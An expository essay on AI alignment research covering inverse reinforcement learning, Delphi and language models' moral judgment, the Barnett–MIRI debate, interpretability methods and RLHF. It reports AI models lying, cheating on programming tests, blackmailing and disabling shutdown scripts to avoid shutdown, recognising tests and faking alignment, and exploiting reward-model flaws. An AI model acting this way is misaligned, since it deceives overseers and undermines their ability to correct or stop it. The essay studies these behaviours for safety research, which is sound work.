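One explanation is that the person likes coffee and chooses well. Another is that the person hates coffee and always makes the worst choice. A third is that the person has no preferences and just reaches for coffee. All three predict the same behavior, but a helpful robot that acted on the second would hide the coffee. More observation can't show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume an observer who can predict everything the person will do.

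Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation either, absurd as it looks. Getting to it from the first takes two minus signs, which add almost no length. Any explanation also has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and "no preferences, just this behavior" contains little else. A realistic account is longer because it also has to specify which of the person's habits are mistakes. The argument depends somewhat on the language used to measure length, and they claim it only for reasonable languages.

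They conclude that an IRL system needs *normative assumptions*, about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot learn these from observation alone. People evidently share many such assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational. IRL can still work on well-specified tasks, where it is fairly safe to assume that a demonstrator is competent.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

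*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two other flaws in plain IRL. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the inferred reward will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. The second is that IRL assumes the person acts as if no robot were there, although a person who wants to be understood would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare filters are and let it try.

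Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the human has a reason to teach the robot about the reward and the robot has a reason to learn.

In their example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the robot. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that treats this as ordinary expert behavior learns only that $\theta$ is below one half. Its average guess is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each,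 worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 at the start but gains 4.1 later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, and robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. But the robot was given the 3 or 10 features of the map that could matter, and only had to learn how much each was worth. The paperclip robot was likewise given the two things that could matter, paperclips and staples. For human values in general, listing the things that could matter is a large part of the problem, and the framework takes that list as given.

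### Delphi

Text is a much richer source than silent behavior, because people write down what they want and which of their own choices they regret. (Speech is behavior too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies in principle. A person could have a planner that always lies.)

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues gathered 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers about everyday situations for *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They used these to train Delphi, starting from an 11-billion-parameter language model that already specialized in commonsense questions. Delphi handled small changes of context well, judging that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong. It agreed with people on 92.8% of judgments it had not trained on, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues took GPT-3's low score as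 evidence that developers need to teach morality explicitly.

Delphi was also easily misled. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* repeats two of its worst answers, that torturing a cat was okay "if others don't see it" and that genocide was okay "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of how people judge and made no claim about how they should. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that a machine that gives moral verdicts inevitably reinforces some norms, whatever its makers intend.

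General models became good at similar questions within two years. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 correctly judged 92.7% of short scenarios and 76.0% of long ones, while GPT-4 correctly judged 96.1% and 80.5%. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) concludes that GPT-4 significantly outperforms earlier models, including Delphi.

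The comparison overstates GPT-4's advantage. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) notes that Delphi's scores on ETHICS come from a version trained on only 100 of the benchmark's examples. Some of the older scores also give credit only when every question in a related group is answered correctly, so they look very low beside GPT-4's accuracy on single questions. The benchmark may have been in GPT-4's training data, and none of these studies ran GPT-4 on Delphi's own test. GPT-4's accuracy also varied with the prompt's wording. It got 95% of the short stories right when the prompt asked about ethical acceptability, but 78% when the prompt asked whether the author had done the right thing.

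Still, GPT-4 had become at least a serious rival to a system built for moral judgment, though little of its own training was aimed at that. OpenAI had trained it with human feedback, which teaches a model something about what people find acceptable. Jiang and colleagues were partly right about explicit teaching, but a separate moral textbook wasn't needed.

Later comparisons used a harder standard. Scientific American describes a study that found no significant difference in perceived value between GPT-4's advice and that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* extends such findings to people with experience of ethical decisions. Its pilot study used twenty dilemmas from the column and showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies, so that differences in style would not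 decide the result. Both studies measured readers' opinions of the advice, which may differ from its actual quality.

### Barnett's argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that results like these should make people at MIRI more optimistic. The argument runs as follows:

1. Aligning a powerful AI involves two problems. One is *value specification*, which means obtaining a function that ranks outcomes as people would. The other is getting the AI to act on that function.
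2. MIRI's researchers used to present both as hard. Soares's 2017 talk, for example, used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom, which floods the room because its instructions leave out nearly everything Mickey cares about.
3. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to ethical questions, and it usually does what people mean even when their words are incomplete.
4. It gives these answers on request. That is more useful than understanding alone, since a machine could understand human values perfectly and lie about them or stay silent.
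5. Developers could therefore ask a successor of GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, and use the answers as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgment.
6. So value specification has turned out easier than MIRI suggested.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them. The standard in step 5 is ordinary human judgment, and Barnett defended it by citing Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, in which the wish leaves out what any normal person would have wanted.

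### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the story, and that the hard part was getting human values into an AI's *preferences*. Yudkowsky would always have expected a superintelligence to *predict* which outcomes people approve of. On this reading, the complexity of human values matters because a complicated target is harder to install as a goal than a simple one. Yudkowsky compared GPT-4's moral knowledge to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings, but friction in them isn't why nobody can build one.

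MIRI's side argued that models acquire knowledge of human values much more easily than concern for them, because false beliefs lead to bad predictions. A model that misunderstands people will make worse predictions about them, and usually about other things, so almost any training for general ability pushes against the mistake. Such training doesn't correct a lack of concern in the same way, since caring less about people doesn't make a model worse at chemistry. In the terms used for the other cases, a model can gain knowledge of human values as an incidental capability, but not concern for them.

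Another participant objected that developers control the training signal and can penalize bad behavior just as consistently as false predictions. This seems right for behavior they can observe. MIRI's side responded that an AI with some unrelated goal could work out that behaving well serves that goal for now. It would earn the same reward as an AI that had the intended goal, so developers could not use reward to tell them apart.

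Soares replied that the ability to answer moral dilemmas as well as an ordinary person is not enough to identify a value function that a very powerful system could safely maximize. Such a system would search for extreme outcomes far from anything people have judged, and might find some that look wonderful but aren't. Soares thought the best approach was probably indirect, with the system aiming at what careful people would want after much more thought. But Soares would not substitute a language model's picture of those people for the people themselves, because small errors in how it represents their reasoning could grow into large differences in the result.

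Bensinger, also at MIRI, found the distinction in step 4 helpful but did not think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. MIRI's side added that people can also get moral judgments by phoning a stranger, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, as another participant pointed out. A stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision at hand, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

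### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree that language models contain a great deal of knowledge about human values, that this knowledge doesn't guarantee good motives, and that MIRI had not expected machines to understand language this well so early. They disagree about whether MIRI used to claim that an explicit, usable value function would itself be hard to get.

The old texts support both readings. MIRI's writers often explained the danger with stories about badly specified goals, and a reader could easily conclude that specification was a large part of the difficulty. But MIRI also stated in its research agenda that it is not sufficient for a system to be smart enough to figure out the intended goals, and Soares could point to a similar warning in the abstract of the paper on value learning.

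The most likely explanation is that these writers expected events to happen in a different order. If designers have to fix a machine's goal before it can understand language, they must write the goal in code, and specifying the goal becomes nearly the same task as getting the machine to pursue it. Language models learned the concepts first, so developers can now train a model to be "helpful" or "harmless" and rely on it having learned roughly what those words mean, as Transformer notes of the written constitution that Anthropic uses for Claude. This changes the problem, even if Yudkowsky is right about where most of the difficulty lies.

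### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Since then, developers have worked with many models that know right from wrong but sometimes do wrong anyway. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) lists examples from early reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on programming tests, and most such models would blackmail people in a simulation to avoid being shut down. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about it. Ignorance probably doesn't explain these failures, since even GPT-4 had done well on moral questions. They therefore support MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring, or at least between knowing and doing.

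The problem then proved quite easy to reduce. Anthropic measures it with automated audits, in which one model sets up a tempting scenario, the model under test responds, and a third model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5, from November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about equal to Opus 4.5. Anthropic added some example conversations, reinforcement learning prompts, and artificial data for its reward model to stop blackmail and similar behavior. Leike reports that the rate of such behavior fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

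A later experiment by Anthropic used even less. The company gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and asked it to fix the model's failures. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one needed just over 2,000 training examples and scored nearly as well as Anthropic's production models.

Two thousand examples could not teach a model human morality from scratch. They probably work because the model already has the relevant concepts and only has to be trained to act on them. This is good evidence for a version of Barnett's view, in which pretraining makes human values easy to specify. But it makes bad values easy to specify too. Leike adds in a footnote that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable. Evidently a model can have the same knowledge whether its values are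 good or bad, as Yudkowsky's side had maintained.

The audits measure behavior, so a model that recognized the test could pass despite having bad motives. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. The resulting model was less aware and less misaligned, and Leike's best guess is that this awareness explains little of the improvement. Leike's optimism also has limits, because many current methods will no longer work the same way once people can't read and understand what models do, as they still can today.

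*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) develops that last point. Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would want. That is striking given Soares's worry about idealized values, though it is only one researcher's impression.

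Hubinger's concern is that the field has so far met only the easy versions of its problems. Early in 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Situation in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a model with bad goals | 5–10% | looks unlikely; estimate now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad persona | 10–15% | has happened, in forms that are easy to detect |
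| Long-term tasks in the real world produce an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | hardly tested, because developers do little such training |

The bad personas of 2025 were easy to detect because they wrote out their reasoning openly and did things AIs do in films, such as blackmail. Hubinger expects more capable models to be able to imitate more realistic and more careful kinds of misaligned AI.

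The third source is closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. A model trained to run a company for years is rewarded for gaining money and influence, and for staying in operation. If it develops its own long-term goals, it has a reason to behave well during training so that training doesn't change them. Its good behavior then earns full reward, so nothing in training pushes its goals back toward what the developers wanted.

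This makes the 2025 results weaker evidence about future systems than they appear. They show that developers can correct bad behavior they can see, but MIRI's central argument was about systems whose behavior looks fine. Hubinger therefore wants developers to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behavior. A more capable model can be better at appearing aligned during a test, but its reasoning about the test may be no harder for developers to detect.

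## Interpretability: full reverse engineering against simpler and learned methods

If a model can behave well in a test despite having bad motives, developers have a reason to look inside it. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the research program that tries to do this. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team originally aimed to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking a network into parts that people can interpret, then describing how those parts interact to produce its behavior.

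For several years the program's main tool was the sparse autoencoder. In 2025 researchers compared it with much simpler methods, and it mostly performed worse. Since then, some of the most useful explanations of what goes on inside language models have come from other language models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Individual neurons are the natural parts to study, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores them as overlapping patterns.

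A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these patterns. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation vector $x$ from a few of them:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Each entry in the dictionary is a *feature*, and $f_i$ measures how active it is on the current token. Training adjusts the directions and the other parameters to minimize

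$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes heavy use of features. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making them longer. A person or a language model later reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "chocolate in recipes".

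Suppose the activations have just two numbers, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "car" and (0.7, 0.7) for "red car". The SAE can rebuild the activation (2.1, 2.1) perfectly from "red" and "car" at strength 2.1 each, with a sparsity penalty of $4.2\lambda$, or from "red car" at strength 3, with a penalty of $3\lambda$. Training will favor "red car" because the loss is lower for shorter descriptions, whether or not the network itself uses any such concept.

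### Tests against probes and prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical problem, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. They compared SAEs with a simpler method, a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and uses the sum to classify the request. A probe learns from labeled examples, so it should do well on requests similar to those examples. The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

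The classifiers' training set contained 4,046 prompts for the chat model Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked harmful, for instance because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$ also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had probably thrown away some of the relevant information.

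The SAE did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. The team removed them, which may have helped the probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) report similar results from probing under difficult conditions. SAEs won on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. The result is more convincing because they had wanted SAEs to win.

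SAEs also did badly at *steering*, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways of getting a model to include a given concept in its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAE features were not competitive. But asking is less useful when the model may not cooperate, which is the case safety researchers care about most.

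One such case came up when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement from its interpretability team, reports that the rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model often recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

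### Discovery and circuit tracing

All of these tests start with a concept the researchers already have in mind. Someone investigating a strange model may not know what to look for, in which case they can't collect labeled examples. Google DeepMind's team still considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovering such unknown concepts. Researchers have used them to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

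This defense seems right, but simpler methods can also be good at discovery. Kantamneni and Engels found that they could identify accidental patterns in datasets without SAEs. In the hidden-goal case, an SAE helped when its own training data included the documents that had taught the model about the goal, and failed when those documents were missing. It may have worked partly as a complicated way to search for them.

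Researchers also use *circuit tracing* to study how features cause one another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this is hard with ordinary SAEs, because each feature is typically a combination of very many neurons. A *transcoder* avoids this problem by learning to imitate what a layer does to its input, using a sparse set of features. Researchers can then trace influence from feature to feature across layers and draw the result as an *attribution graph*.

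Anthropic's team used this approach on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before starting the next, Claude 3.5 Haiku already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. Readers couldn't tell this from the finished poem, because a model that improvised the second line might have ended it with the same word.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give a worked example closer to safety. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their questions, each of which had two possible answers. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature in *attention*, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. As a result, the model attended less to the correct answer.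 Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

A simpler steering direction for refusal might also have restored the accuracy, but it would not have shown how the harmful sentence changed the answer. An intervention confirmed the mechanism. However, the mechanism explains only one narrow behavior in one model, which suggests how much work a complete account would take.

### Language models that describe activations

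Looking at features one by one takes a lot of human reading. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 do this reading for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the description by comparing the predictions with the real values. Most descriptions scored poorly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites this work for its warning that a label may perform well on some data but fail on different data.

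Better models have made the same approach much more effective. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after running experiments on them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with activity predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that this kind of replacement could repair.

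Other researchers have trained models to read a whole activation vector and answer questions about it. These *activation oracles* learn from cases where the answer is known, for example because the original prompt told the model to discuss quantum mechanics. Such cases are limited, and an oracle can guess some answers from the wording of the question without using the activation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. (Kantamneni had moved from testing SAEs to helping develop an alternative to them.) A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation $h$ into a text description $z$, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training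 minimizes the average error

$$\|h - \text{reconstructor}(z)\|^2$$

The method has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes a summary of what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this stage, the verbalizer wrote nonsense.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor comes closer to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

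The first stage typically scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

An NLA is like an SAE with English in place of the dictionary. It isn't limited to a fixed list of features, and nobody has to work out what the features mean, but its descriptions can contain fabricated claims.

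### How researchers check the descriptions

The reconstruction score can't show whether a description is true. Two networks that train together could develop a private code, in which false or meaningless phrases help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the meaning seems to carry most of the information. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that in artificial settings where the truth was known, jointly trained pairs consistently came to rely on false statements. A false statement keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated, so those two tests could miss this kind of code.

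The descriptions contain many false details. One named a particular Korean chronicle when the passage was about Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased on other models and proposed a different training signal that limits this increase.

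Interventions provide better evidence. For the rhyming couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, then steered the model in the direction of the difference. Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended on "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

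NLA descriptions can sometimes help uncover a specific fact about a model or its training. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark used models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how these models' activations differed from the original model's revealed the word in most cases.

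A model's belief that it is being tested is harder to verify because nobody can observe it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation in ways that should strengthen or weaken the belief, and the NLA's measurements generally changed as expected. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test. It flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, or two transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The percentages are useful for comparisons, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

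The most direct comparison with SAEs was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models used in training. It had learned about these flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, from documents describing an invented Oxford study. An AI agent had to find the root cause of the model's odd behavior. Agents with an NLA could find it without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual quirks such as the chocolate but not the idea that connected them. But when agents could search only the pretraining documents, plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

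NLAs also can't replace circuit tracing. When Opus 4.6 calculated 491, received 492 from a rigged calculator and reported 491 without comment, the NLA's description suggested that the model was relying on an answer it had worked out in advance. An attribution graph then confirmed that this earlier answer had more influence than the calculator's. An NLA describes one activation at a time and can't trace such influences by itself. It also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens per activation.

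### The laboratories' change of priorities

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do more basic science on SAEs and scale them to larger models. After the 2025 tests, it gave SAE research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team goes further and gives up complete reverse engineering as its goal. It now chooses a safety problem, finds a measurable task that tracks progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores without knowing what a lower but still imperfect score would be useful for. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, now thinks the most ambitious version of the program is "probably dead", according to an interview summary by podcast host Robert Wiblin.

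Anthropic's team announced its own shift on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Lindsey sees a growing need for monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

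Critics of the pragmatic approach think its supporters give up too early. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging the work by performance on tasks will displace understanding, and that NLAs fail on both performance and understanding because they can invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it, but expects too many researchers to choose it anyway because they enjoy it.

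### Was the program overtaken?

SAEs have disappointed as detectors mostly because simpler baselines outperformed them. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern Sutton described, because linear probes are older than SAEs, need far less computation, and did better without any improvement in general models.

Scale had a more indirect effect through reasoning models, which write out much of their thinking and so gave researchers an easier alternative to examining their internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, DeepMind's team read its reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown did, the model always complied. But reading the reasoning is becoming less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without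 writing down its reasoning, and gives this as one reason interpretability has become more urgent.

NLAs come closer to the usual pattern, since they depend on what a general model already knows about language and, apparently, about its own activations. But researchers still needed a targeted program to bring out that knowledge.

The shorter time horizon and slow progress help explain why both laboratories stopped aiming for a complete account. Lindsey's team now has real incidents to investigate, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers. DeepMind's team wants results within about ten years, and especially within the next two to five. The deadline is only part of its case, because it says it would want quick feedback even if human-level AI were 20 years away.

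Some researchers at the startup Goodfire think the field abandoned the original plan because of a mistake. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in early image models, and blames flawed architectures and weak tools. In the last layer of one such model, almost no neurons made sense. With later architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata therefore thinks researchers can study neurons directly, with AI agents running the experiments. The essay calls this a working hypothesis, and even if every neuron had a good description, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together. OpenAI has nonetheless held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability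 Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

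## Which engineered techniques lasted, and why

Scale was often only part of the reason that a targeted program lost its lead, and it doesn't explain why sparse autoencoders lost to linear probes, an older method that needs less compute. The table compares eleven programs, with years counted from each program's founding paper or test to the first result that roughly matched it.

| Target ability | What matched the program | Years | What survived | What was left unsolved |
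|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning image classes from a few examples | ordinary pretraining on the same images | 3 (2017–2020) | class averages, training on episodes | unusual images such as X-rays |
| Resolving pronouns | a larger language model, to within two points | 10 (2010–2020) | the tests, as benchmarks | sensitivity to wording |
| Combining familiar words in new commands | a general model with a prompt designed for the task | 5 (2017–2022) | splitting a problem into steps | learning this from little data |
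| Programming contests | general reinforcement learning | 3 (2022–2025) | generating many programs and selecting a few | equal results from small models |
| Olympiad proofs | general reinforcement learning | 1 (2024–2025) | Lean as a checker | checking proofs in ordinary language |
| Predicting protein shapes | no general language model | not matched | pair representation | proteins with few known relatives |
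| Predictions from tables | no general language model | not matched | explicit meta-learning | data from new sources |
| Recognizing objects in new kinds of images | more varied data | hard to date; by 2021 | the measure of effective robustness | images unlike any in the training data |
| Resisting adversarial attacks | nothing | not matched | adversarial training | attacks the defender did not plan for |
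| Judging what people value | language models trained with human feedback | 23 from inverse reinforcement learning, 2 from Delphi | learning a reward from people's judgments | motives |
| Detecting concepts inside a model | linear probes | none, since probes are older | discovery of unknown concepts | a full account of the mechanisms |

The intervals seem to shrink, from ten years for pronouns to one for Olympiad proofs. Some of that is an artifact, because a program that began in 2024 can be on the list of overtaken programs in 2026 only if a general model caught up within two years. The starting point is also partly a choice, as the two figures for human values show.

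Much of the pattern depends on whether ordinary data contain examples of the ability. Web pages are full of pronouns, moral opinions and drawings of bananas, but they contain few protein coordinates or hospital records. The amount of data matters too, as with ESMFold's protein sequences. The contests are a partial exception. The web has plenty of solutions, but general models did not win medals until developers could reward them for answers that a computer had checked. Automatic checking can apparently make up for a shortage of good examples.

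More data helps much less with worst-case performance, such as under adversarial attacks, and it does little to improve a model's motives. Most of the improvement on both problems came from developers working on them directly.

Most of the techniques that lasted contain little knowledge specific to one task. Averaging the examples of a class works with any network's features, and Lean can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. The scoring weights tuned for one programming contest and the networks built around SCAN's grammar did not spread in the same way. AlphaFold's pair representation is an exception because it builds in a fact about distances. But that fact is true of every molecule, whereas the structure module that DeepMind dropped was designed for amino acids. A commenter on *A Better Lesson* (2019), Rodney Brooks's reply to Sutton, suggests the good rule that built-in knowledge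 should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main example of targeted safety work that scale did not make unnecessary. It began as a collaboration between the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down, such as scrambling an egg. They worried that a system trained on a rough approximation of such a goal would satisfy the approximation rather than the person.

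Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a simulated world, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to get more predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the person's choices. Its output is the reward that the agent tries to increase.

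If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

For instance, if the first clip's predicted reward is 2 higher than the second's, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

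In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. Human feedback could also be fooled. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines that helped people judge depth.

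Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can only state preferences. But the Atari agents had no list of the features that could matter, so the reward model had to learn from the screen what people cared about.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own. It trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred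 InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. For requests from OpenAI's customers, less than 2% extra compute had therefore improved responses more than a hundredfold increase in model size had. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rankings, because InstructGPT also learned from the contractors' demonstrations. Most of the judges had also helped produce the training data, though a separate group of contractors had about the same preferences.

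Size alone had not made GPT-3 reliably follow instructions because it was trained to predict web pages, where a question may be followed by another question. InstructGPT needed relatively little additional training to become more helpful, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages even though its new training data were almost all in English. Pretraining had already given the model much of the ability to follow instructions, and human feedback trained it to use that ability.

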